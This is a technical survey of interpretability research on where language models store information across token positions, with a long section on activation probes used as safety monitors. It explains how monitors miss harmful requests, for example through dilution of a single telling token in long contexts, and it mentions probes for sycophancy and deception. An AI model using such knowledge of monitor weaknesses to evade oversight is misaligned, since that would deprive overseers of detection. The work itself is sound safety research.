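Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction in the hidden states captures most of how models track whether a text is positive or negative. They found this direction most effectively by searching for the one along which swapping values between a positive and a negative text changes the model's answer most.

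One prompt for GPT-2 Small had the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the last token, "is", some attention heads read the sentiment directly from "incredible" and "enjoyed". Other heads first write the sentiment to the second "movie", and heads at "is" read it from that word too.

Commas play a similar part in Pythia 2.8B. The researchers gave it short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, ending in a phrase such as "John feels very". If John hates parties, the model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and only secondarily to the words before it. These heads wrote what they read to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it.

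Tigges and colleagues measured how much the commas matter by patching in values from a story with the opposite preferences. They held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the commas. Patching the phrases and their commas reduced the difference between the scores for the two answers by 75 percent. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37 percent, about as much as patching only the phrases before them, which reduced it by 38 percent.

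The balance shifted further toward punctuation when irrelevant sentences, for example about a red hat, separated the preference from the question. Each preference in this version ended in a full stop. The table gives the effect of patching the full stops divided by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
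| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

These are only four distances in one model, and all of them are short.

The researchers then tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent, while erasing random directions changed it by less than 1 point. Erasing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. The commas' share was smaller when measured by the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative", which shrank by 71 percent when the direction was erased everywhere but by only 18 percent when it was erased at the commas.

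Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state caused a 19-point drop, only slightly more than erasing the sentiment direction alone, so the commas apparently contributed little besides sentiment to this task. Pre-caching is a plausible reason for the model to store sentiment there.

### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found something similar for true and false statements. Their prompt gave Llama 2 13B two labeled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", to which the model should answer "FALSE". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE".

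States in three places had a large effect. The first was the city's name, where the states probably represent Chicago or Toronto. The second was the end of the prompt, where the logit lens already showed words like "true". The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so their states can differ only because of information that attention moved from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model uses these states to store whether the statement is true.

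In most of the other experiments, the input was only the statement, so the full stop was the final position. The full stop also worked better than the word before it, where the main differences between states sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a group whether or not they were true.

To test whether the model uses this information, they took the average state of true statements minus the average state of false ones, and added this vector to the states at the end of a false statement. With D as the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", they calculated

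effect = [D(false statement, shifted) − D(false statement)] / [D(true statement) − D(false statement)]

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones. The vector was estimated from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then tested on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97.

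Marks and Tegmark also made a vector from text unrelated to truth, using passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. It worked fairly well, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. True statements about Spanish words are more probable as text than false ones, so part of the original result may come from plausibility.

In Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, patching showed the summary at the end of statements about cities but not at the end of statements about Spanish words. Adding the truth vector at the end of the Spanish-word statements still had an effect of 0.81. Such an effect therefore shows that the model responds to truth information at that position, but not that the model would normally put it there.

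### How general the pattern is

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested three models by setting hidden states to zero at chosen positions while the models answered questions about a text. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when almost all states except those at full stops and question marks were set to zero, but it fell dramatically when only the states at full stops and question marks were set to zero.

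The other two models depended on punctuation much less. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it wasn't both sufficient and necessary in any layer. A vector of zeros is far from anything a model normally computes, so a collapse in performance after zeroing is weaker evidence than good performance without the other tokens. The GPT-2 test for necessity removed full stops and question marks together, so it doesn't show what full stops contribute alone.

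Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind measured how much a token's state depends on distant text. They ran a model on long passages, ran it again on only the last few tokens of each passage, and compared the final token's state in the two runs. After the first layer, ordinary words and word fragments had nearly the same state with ten tokens of context as with the full passage. States at punctuation were substantially less similar.

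If punctuation tokens hold summaries of the preceding clause, that would explain this, but the researchers list another possibility. Models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as a "resting position", and its hidden state then becomes very large. Shortening a passage may turn an ordinary full stop into a resting position, which would change its hidden state for reasons unrelated to meaning.

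Punctuation can therefore be a good place to read a property of the preceding clause, but how well this works depends on the model, the layer, the type of statement and which punctuation mark is read. In a review that praises the acting before a comma and describes the ending after it, the comma may hold more information about the praise than the final full stop does.

### Harmfulness and refusal at neighboring boundaries

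Chat templates add tokens that mark the boundary between the user's last word and the reply. Researchers usually read the hidden state at the last of these tokens. That state differs between requests a chat model refuses and requests it accepts, but because most refused requests are also harmful, the difference could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal using requests that models handle wrongly. They read the model's states at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. At each position, they formed one reference cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the states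 for harmful instructions that the model had accepted and for harmless ones that it had refused.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

The model's states group by whether the instruction is harmful at the last instruction token, and by what the model is about to do at the last template token. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, so access can't explain the difference. The researchers also checked adjacent positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the last instruction token.

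A researcher who reads only the last template token could easily mislabel the result. A probe trained there on ordinary requests would separate harmful from harmless ones well, but it would misclassify the harmful requests that the model accepts, which a safety monitor most needs to catch. A detector that Zhao and colleagues based on the model's internal representation of harmfulness did better on some difficult cases. On harmful prompts that used persuasion, it was 75 percent accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

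The clustering test shows which property dominates the overall similarity between states, but it doesn't rule out that harmfulness is also encoded at the last template token. A probe trained on all four kinds of instruction might still recover it there.

### The reply-inversion test

Clusters also don't show what information the model uses. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token by subtracting the average state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the states of a harmless instruction made the model refuse, as did adding a refusal direction identified in earlier research. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But because adding either one leads to a refusal, refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different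 things.

The researchers therefore designed a question that the model should answer with agreement when an instruction is harmful. They put the user's request into a statement, such as "User wants to make a cake", and asked whether this could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

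Readers found parts of the researchers' online summary of this work confusing. One sentence reversed the expected answers, stating that harmful instructions lead to refusal words in this test. The question's wording shows that this is a mistake, since "Certainly" is the right answer for a harmful request.

Another reader asked what counted as a refusal. The refusal rate was the share of replies containing phrases like "Sorry" in the earlier steering experiment, but the share of "No" answers in the inversion test. A model that answers "No" has answered the question, whereas refusing would mean declining to answer. The reader argued that if the refusal direction produces only a "No" here, that might even count against the idea that the direction controls refusal.

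The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" as refusal because the prompt allowed only "Certainly" or "No". They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, since adding it makes the model produce whichever words express refusal in context. They expected that without the two-word restriction, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still answer something like "No".

In the cake example, the model answers "No" even without steering, so the same answer after steering could mean that the refusal direction promotes "No" or that it has no effect. The example of a harmful request is more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly" there, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The direction evidently favors a negative word even when that word implies the opposite judgment. It is still unclear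 whether the direction also represents a decision to decline.

The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't depend on how one defines refusal. The direction moved the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which a direction that simply promotes refusal should not do. *HARC* (2026) builds on the distinction between harmfulness and refusal with a training method that links the two directions in both the prompt and the response.

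### Five tokens too late

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) reports what happened when the researchers corrected the token position they were reading from. They studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer chat model, represents the choice between short-term and long-term benefits. Each text was a question followed by an answer focused on either the short term or the long term. The researchers put each text in the user's turn, applied the chat template and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

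The probe at first read the last token of the sequence, which in Qwen's template is the newline after "assistant" in every prompt. Moving the probe to the last token of the answer itself, five places earlier, raised its best accuracy from about 93 to 99.2 percent. A steering vector v was also computed at each position, as the average state for long-term answers minus the average state for short-term ones.

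The length of this vector, its norm, rose from 2.62 to 30.30. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the old vector was "essentially normalized noise".

The gain in accuracy is a good reason to prefer the earlier token for this task. But probes on the newline still reached 93 percent, while control probes with shuffled labels reached only about 50 percent, which is chance. The newline must have held a good deal of information about the answer, which attention had brought there.

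The larger norm by itself says little, because hidden states at different tokens can differ in overall size. What matters for telling two groups apart is the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each group. With s as the standard deviation along v, that is

separation = ‖v‖ / s

Multiplying every state at a position by ten makes ‖v‖ ten times larger, but s grows by the same factor, so the groups are no easier to separate. Google DeepMind's researchers describe very large states at some full stops and line breaks, which shows how much size can vary for reasons other than content.

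Moving from the newline to the last token of the answer also gave up the control that a fixed token provides, because the last answer token differs from text to text. If long-term answers tend to end in different words from short-term ones, this difference becomes part of v and makes it longer. The wording probably helps the probes, since those at the last answer token were already about 80 percent accurate at layer 0, where the model has done little processing. It can't be the whole explanation, because the best probe remained more than 95 percent accurate on a second set of texts with different vocabulary.

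For steering, the norm doesn't matter at all, because the researchers rescaled the vector to length 1 before using it. With α as the strength, they added it to the state at each position:

h′ = h + α × v / ‖v‖

This step gives a vector of length 2.62 and one of length 30.30 the same length, so they can differ only in direction. The published comparison of the two reading positions reports accuracy and norm. Showing that the new vector steers better would require applying both vectors at the same strength and comparing the model's answers.

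Higher probe accuracy also doesn't guarantee better steering. The probe did best at layer 26, but adding the vector worked best at layers 19 to 22. The researchers scored each setting by how much more probability the model assigned to long-term answers than to short-term ones, on a logarithmic scale. The score was 0.17 without steering. At a steering strength of 20, it rose to between 0.68 and 0.72 at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26.

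### From a time horizon to a choice

The same study shows why the template tokens shouldn't count as empty. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model 4,588 prompts with a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Most prompts also set a time horizon, ranging from seconds to centuries. The researchers projected the states at each template token onto the directions in which those states varied most.

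At the token that ends the user's turn, the states were ordered by time horizon, but those from prompts that led to a short-term choice overlapped with those from prompts that led to a long-term one. Three tokens later, at "assistant", the two groups were clearly separated. The table lists the last six positions of a prompt in Qwen's template, counted backward from the end. The first and last rows come from the probes on finished answers, and the others from the experiment on the model's own choices.

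| Index | Token | What the researchers found there |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | Last token of the user's text | Type of answer readable with 99.2% accuracy |
| −5 | End-of-turn marker | Time horizon in order, choices overlapping |
| −4 | Newline | First, noisy signs of the choice |
| −3 | Start-of-turn marker | Choices further apart |
| −2 | "assistant" | Choices clearly separated |
| −1 | Newline | Type of answer readable with about 93% accuracy |

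The best position therefore depends on the question. The end of a text is the best place to find what kind of answer the text contains, while a position a few tokens later is better for finding what the model is about to choose. Zhao and colleagues also found the signal for refusal at these later tokens.

The evidence for this sequence is descriptive, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues judged the separation from plots and gave no statistical test for it. At the "assistant" token, the choices were separate starting in the early layers, although the researchers place the conversion of horizon into choice in layers 18 to 24. Some of the separation may therefore come from visible differences between prompts, such as the horizon they mention.

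A single template token can also hold several kinds of information at once. Probes on the same tokens and layers predicted, with about 95 percent accuracy, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. The direction they used was orthogonal to the one for time preference.

### Printing the token

Before saving any hidden states, researchers can easily check a final position by decoding the token at the chosen index and printing it with its neighbors, for perhaps twenty prompts of different lengths. In Qwen's template, index −1 would print as a blank line, so it clearly isn't the end of the user's text. The printout also shows whether the index lands on padding. Even index −6 needs checking, because it may be a word in one text and a full stop in another.

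The next step is to train the same probe at every boundary token: the last word, the punctuation after it and each template token. For a generated reply, this should include the exact answer tokens. Each position needs its own best layer, chosen on separate validation data, and a baseline that uses only the token's identity. Without that baseline, a high score at the last word could just reflect which word it is.

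If probes at two neighboring positions score equally well, the training data may not distinguish the properties those positions hold. When the model refuses every harmful request in the data and accepts every harmless one, a probe for harmfulness and a probe for refusal give the same results. Testing both positions on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses shows which property each probe has learned.

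## Monitoring long texts with probes

A developer who monitors a chat model for misuse usually can't know where in a text the evidence will be. A dangerous request may be the last sentence of a prompt or one line in a large codebase. A probe at the last prompt token can detect the request only if attention has carried enough information about it to that position. A monitor can instead score every position and combine the scores, but the rule for combining them will cause some errors.

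### Pooling rules

Let h(i) be the hidden state at one layer for position i of a text with n tokens. A linear probe with direction w gives each position a score, s(i) = w · h(i). The table lists the main ways to get one score for the whole text.

| Pooling rule | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s(n) |
| Mean | (1/n) × Σ s(i) |
| Maximum | highest s(i) |
| Rolling mean | highest value of (1/T) × [s(i) + … + s(i+T−1)] |
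| Attention | Σ a(i) × [v · h(i)], with a(i) = exp[q · h(i)] / Σ exp[q · h(j)] |
| MultiMax | sum over heads k of the highest v_k · y(i) |

The rolling mean averages the scores in every window of T neighboring tokens and keeps the highest average. Attention pooling learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each position gets, and a vector v, which determines what that position adds to the score. The weights a(i) add up to 1. MultiMax passes each hidden state through a small network, whose output is y(i). Each head then scores every position using its own vector v_k and contributes the highest of those scores.

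McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also tested softmax pooling, where a position's own score sets its weight:

a(i) = exp[s(i)/φ] / Σ exp[s(j)/φ]

With a very large φ this is the mean, and with φ close to zero it is the maximum.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use a further rule, covariance pooling, in probes that estimate whether a model's forecast is right. It takes two learned projections of each hidden state, multiplies them and averages the products:

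c(a, b) = (1/n) × Σ [l_a · h(i)] × [r_b · h(i)]

A large value means that two features tend to be strong at the same positions, which averaging each feature separately can't show. Sarfati and colleagues also give a general argument for pooling. Each hidden state compresses and filters context from earlier tokens, so many positions together can contain information that no single position keeps.

### One telling token among a thousand

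Suppose a probe gives one relevant token a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. In a 20-token message, the mean is 8/20 = 0.4, so a developer might set the alarm threshold at 0.2. In a 1,000-token document, the mean is 0.008, and the monitor misses the relevant token. The maximum is 8 in both texts, and a rolling mean over ten tokens peaks at 0.8 in both. The last-token score is 0 unless the relevant token comes last. In a real model, attention may raise the last token's score, but this isn't guaranteed.

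Attention pooling falls in between. If q · h(i) is 5 at the telling token and 0 everywhere else, that token gets a weight of

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

When a probe weights tokens by a softmax over learned scores, a token that scores 5 higher than the others, which all score the same, gets 89 percent of the weight in a text of 20 tokens, 13 percent in a text of 1,000 and 0.02 percent in a text of 900,000. The learned weights delay the dilution but don't prevent it.

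Lowering the alarm threshold for long texts doesn't make the mean score a reliable way to detect a single telling token. Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 1,000 such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.032, four times the 0.008 that a telling token with a score of 8 adds to the mean. If the ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 1,000 is almost always between 2.5 and 4.5, so a score of 8 still stands out.

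When the evidence is spread across a text, the mean token score detects it better than the maximum does. If every token in a harmful text scores 0.2 higher than in a harmless one, the mean also rises by 0.2, which is six times its standard deviation. The maximum rises by the same amount, but it varies by about 0.35 from text to text, so the change is hard to detect.

The maximum also raises more false alarms as texts grow, because every additional token is another chance to exceed the alarm. If p is the chance that an ordinary token does so, and tokens are independent, then

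false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on each token, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.2 percent for 20 tokens, 9.5 percent for 1,000 and 63 percent for 10,000. Keeping that chance at 1 percent for 900,000 tokens would require a per-token rate of about 1 in 90 million. In practice, neighboring tokens have similar scores, so the chance rises more slowly with length. The developer can also raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss weaker evidence.

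### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training data were about 8,000 synthetic messages of roughly 20 to 200 words. They tested the probes on six other datasets, mostly real conversations and documents, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data.

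Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences, while the last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and a rolling mean over 40 tokens came close to these only on a set of doctor–patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while the maximum reflects only the highest-scoring token. Even the attention probe sometimes gave single words too much weight. It classified a message about picking up a food order through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

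Averaged over the six datasets, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.916. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of low-stakes texts, the probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language model used as a monitor. But the probe needs only about 16,000 operations per token, because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states, while running Llama 3.3 70B as a separate monitor takes about 140 billion. The researchers therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

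*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, repeats part of this comparison with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and finds the opposite order for the top two rules. On one of the same six test sets, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755, and the last token with content 0.69 (the researchers removed the template tokens). On new texts from the synthetic training set, attention pooling was slightly better than mean pooling, at 0.996 and 0.993. The attention weights may therefore have fitted something particular to the synthetic messages, which had a median length of 58 tokens. But the difference of 0.019 on that test set is small, and both rules clearly beat the last token.

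### From short prompts to a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran a much harder test of length. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts and a few conversations with several turns. To make long test texts, they placed short requests before, after or between whole code repositories, and the harmless texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of harmless coding prompts it flagged.

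| Monitor | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
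| Attention, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes work on short prompts but miss nearly all the attacks in long ones, as expected from the dilution argument. Probes that take a maximum detect these attacks, but they raise more false alarms on long harmless texts than on short ones. Both kinds of harmless text contain the same kind of coding requests, so the extra false alarms come from the code around the requests. With 20 heads, the false alarm rate rises from about 1 percent on short texts to 82 percent on long ones, probably because MultiMax adds up one maximum per head and each maximum grows with the length of the text.

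Among the probes trained only on short texts, the best compromise was a rolling-window attention probe. It applies attention pooling within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Text outside a window can't dilute the signal within it, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens.

Attention pooling can handle long texts if it is trained on them. Including them made training 22 times as expensive, because the hidden states of texts with up to a million tokens don't fit into the accelerators' memory. Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It started from attention pooling and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of these further, and both used something like MultiMax, although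 the search used no long texts.

The comparison in the table is imperfect because the mean and moving-average probes are linear, while the others first apply a small network to each hidden state. The researchers' linear probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression on other datasets, which they attribute to training settings meant for larger probes. This could explain some of the mean probe's errors on short prompts, but is unlikely to explain the jump from 14 to 99 percent on long ones.

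The researchers also set every alarm threshold using short prompts. The attention probe's false alarm rate of 0.0 percent on long texts suggests that all its scores had fallen, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed. The table shows missed attacks on long texts, although the researchers describe attention pooling as prone to false alarms there. The false alarm rate did reach 44 percent when they trained a probe with attention pooling and then replaced the pooling with a maximum at test time.

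These experiments didn't include a last-token probe, so they don't show whether one would have detected any of the requests placed after the code.

### Personal data in a long document

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) compares a single vector with two probes that use the whole sequence. One is MultiMax. The other uses a small transformer layer that predicts several tokens ahead, which many recent models include to speed up text generation. This probe adds a learned vector after the text, lets the layer attend from there to all earlier positions, and classifies the layer's output. It also reads a final position, but training has adapted that position to collect evidence for the task.

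In their first experiment, they took documents without personal data and inserted a synthetic document full of personal details into half of them. They cut every text to 2,048 tokens, trained the probes on 1,000 texts from Qwen3.5-9B and tested them on 100. The single-vector probe was 72 percent accurate, and both sequence probes were 100 percent. The table also includes four other tasks with the same model.

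| Task | Test texts | Single vector | MultiMax | Speculative probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden personal data | 100 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Conflicting instructions | 300 | 80.2% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| Branched or linear reasoning | 200 | 76.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Repetitive reasoning | 200 | 89.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Unsafe prompts | 500 | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2% |

With 100 test texts, the single-vector probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63 to 81 percent, and the perfect scores are compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent. The gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because Zhang and colleagues call the baseline a "last-token" probe yet describe its input as the mean of the last layer's hidden states. The result demonstrates dilution if the probe used the mean. If it used the last token, the model had not moved enough information about the personal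 data to that position. For the other four tasks, the paper specifies the last token of the text.

The probes also read different layers. MultiMax used a middle layer, while the single-vector probe used the last, where the model uses only the final position's state to choose the next token. A last-token probe in a middle layer might have done better. However, the speculative probe also starts from last-layer states, yet it clearly beats the baseline on hidden data and conflicting instructions, so the layer alone can't explain the gap. The module's extra computation might explain part of it.

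Finally, the harmless documents had nothing inserted into them, so a probe could tell the two groups apart by detecting a passage in a different style, without detecting personal data. Inserting harmless synthetic passages into the harmless documents would have tested this.

The instruction-conflict task avoids that problem. In one example, the system prompt requires at least 27 highlighted sections and the user asks for exactly 26. MultiMax outperformed the last-token probe by 12 to 14 percentage points on all four models tested (three sizes of Qwen3.5, plus MiniCPM4.1-8B). MultiMax scores each position separately, but it can probably detect a conflict between two parts of a text because the model has already compared them. In the example, attention can carry information about "27" to the position of "26", so the state there may already reflect the conflict, and taking the maximum over positions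 can pick it out.

### Tasks that favor the last token

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026) gives the strongest evidence for using the last token of the text. The study covers true and false answers to questions, and positive and negative reviews, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 12 comparisons with either the maximum or the mean, the last token was significantly better in 8 and never significantly worse.

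Six of the eight wins were over the maximum, whose AUROC was 0.04 to 0.10 lower. In these comparisons, the researchers estimated the probe's direction at the last token and applied it to every position, where hidden states can differ for many other reasons. As they point out, the result shows that such a direction doesn't transfer well to other tokens, but not how a probe trained on all tokens would do.

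The comparison with the mean is fairer, because the researchers estimated a new direction from the averaged states. The last token was better on true and false answers by 0.007 to 0.016, a significant difference in two of the three models. On reviews, the mean was better by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not significant in any model after correction for the number of tests. The two methods are therefore nearly equal when each uses a direction estimated for it. The texts were also short, either a single answer or the first 120 words of a review, so averaging had little opportunity to dilute the signal.

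The last token worked best by a clearer margin in one experiment in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The probe had to detect sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. A typical reply was "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the honest version differed only in the country. On arithmetic claims, which were not in the training data, the best last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.879. Attention pooling also did well, and in one example it gave 38 percent of its weight to the answer word. Mean pooling did worst because it averaged that word with an opening that all replies shared.

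The mean was again best on deception, the third behavior in the study, with an AUROC of 0.722 across two new datasets, compared with 0.696 for the best last-token probe. Attention pooling therefore did worse than the mean on two of the three behaviors and better on the one where the evidence was at the end.

### What predicts the better rule

The location of the evidence predicts these results better than the length of the text does. Zhang and colleagues provide a good test because two of their tasks use the same pool of reasoning traces, which typically have 1,000 to 6,000 tokens. The last token did about as well as MultiMax at detecting whether the reasoning kept returning to the same points, but MultiMax was 7 to 12.5 points better in all four models at detecting whether the reasoning had explored several hypotheses in parallel.

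A likely reason is that in a repetitive trace, the model often reaches an answer and then keeps rechecking it, so the repetition continues near the end. Branching may happen early and leave little evidence in the final state.

Text length matters more when it differs between training and use. In Kramár and colleagues' tests with Gemma 2 9B, attention probes outperformed MultiMax by less than 0.01 in AUROC on short texts like those they were trained on. The same kind of attention probe missed most attacks on the long code prompts. A developer who expects long texts should therefore test on them, even if training on them costs too much.

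The best way to combine token positions also depends on the number of labeled examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean was best with little training data, and that attention and softmax pooling needed more data to overtake it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found a similar advantage for the last token with only 100 examples. Simple rules don't require learning where the evidence is, which helps when data is scarce. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes that take a maximum varied more between training runs with different random starting weights, so a single run can be misleading.

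The computation needed to run a probe is rarely a good reason to read only one position. On a 2,048-token text, MultiMax uses about 840 million multiplications for Qwen3.5-9B, roughly 100 times as many as the single-vector probe. But the model uses about 18 trillion to process the text, so MultiMax adds about 0.005 percent to the total. Storing hidden states from every position for training takes more resources than running the probe.

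A change in the kind of text can matter more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognize unsafe prompts, then tested them on a different dataset, WildGuardMix. MultiMax's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 69.0 percent, the same as the last-token probe's, while a version of the speculative probe stayed at 79 percent.

Probes that use the mean have the same problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged hidden states over all tokens of a reply to predict whether it was unsafe. They tested their probes on replies to prompts from Toxic-chat, a collection of user messages. The average AUROC was 0.886 for probes trained on data from Toxic-chat and 0.727 for probes trained on another collection, BeaverTails. That loss of 0.16 is almost twice the gap between the mean and the last token on high-stakes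 conversations.

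## Patching, steering and circuit discovery across positions

Averaging a probe's scores over a long text can hide the one token that matters, and searching for circuits poses a similar problem. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation graph that reproduces its behavior on a task. The graph's nodes are mainly attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one is part of the input to the other. Many automatic search methods give each edge a single score that sums its effects at all positions.

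Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much adding scores across positions distorts the results, and developed a method that scores each position separately. Adding the scores hides which positions mattered. Reading only the last position is a different mistake, because it never measures the earlier ones.

### Effects that cancel

One of their test prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Let M be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". To test an edge from node u to node v by patching, a researcher replaces what u sends to v with what u would have sent on a prompt with other names, then measures the change in M. Doing this for every edge takes a very long time, because GPT-2 Small has almost 600,000 edges on such a prompt when each position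 counts separately. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from gradients:

score(u → v) = (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of u on the original prompt, z*_u is its output on the other prompt, and ∇_v M measures how M responds to a small change in the input to v. The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly with that input.

Suppose a prompt has three positions, and three edges have these scores:

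| Edge | Scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Last position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100, −60, −40 | 0 | −40 |
| B | +5, +5, +5 | +15 | +5 |
| C | +40, +40, +40 | +120 | +40 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but its scores sum to zero across positions, so a method that adds the scores ranks it last. Edge C ranks first because it has a moderate effect at every position. A researcher who scores only the last position would find A and C equally important and would get the wrong sign for A's main effect.

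To measure how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task in two ways. One ranking added up absolute values, so nothing could cancel. The other let positive and negative scores cancel across positions within each prompt. Of the top 1 percent of edges, 17.1 percent differed between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9 percent when the researchers used a single rule on different subsets of the prompts. For the top 10 percent of edges, the figures were 12.1 and 2.3 percent. A similar comparison showed that summing also favors edges like C, with 17.5 percent of the top 1 percent changing.

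So more than four fifths of the top edges were the same either way. The comparison also counts edges but doesn't measure how much the changed ones affect the answer, and it covers one task in one small model.

### Edges between positions

The formula for edge attribution patching applies only when u and v are at the same position. Attention connects different positions, so Haklay and colleagues added three kinds of edge. For a head at "to" that attends to "Mary", they can replace

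- the value at "Mary", which tests what the head copies
- the key at "Mary", which tests what makes the head attend to that token
- the query at "to", which tests what the last position contributes to the match

In each case they recompute the head's output with the one replaced vector. With z as the original output and z* as the new one, the score is

score = (z* − z) · ∇_z M

This takes full account of how the replacement changes the head's attention weights, and approximates only what happens after the head.

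The researchers build the circuit backward from the model's output at the last prompt token. At each step, they add whichever edge into the existing circuit has the largest absolute score. The search can follow edges from the final position to any earlier one.

They first tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. They measured faithfulness in two ways:

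soft faithfulness = M(circuit) / M(full model)

hard faithfulness = share of prompts where the circuit and the full model predict the same token

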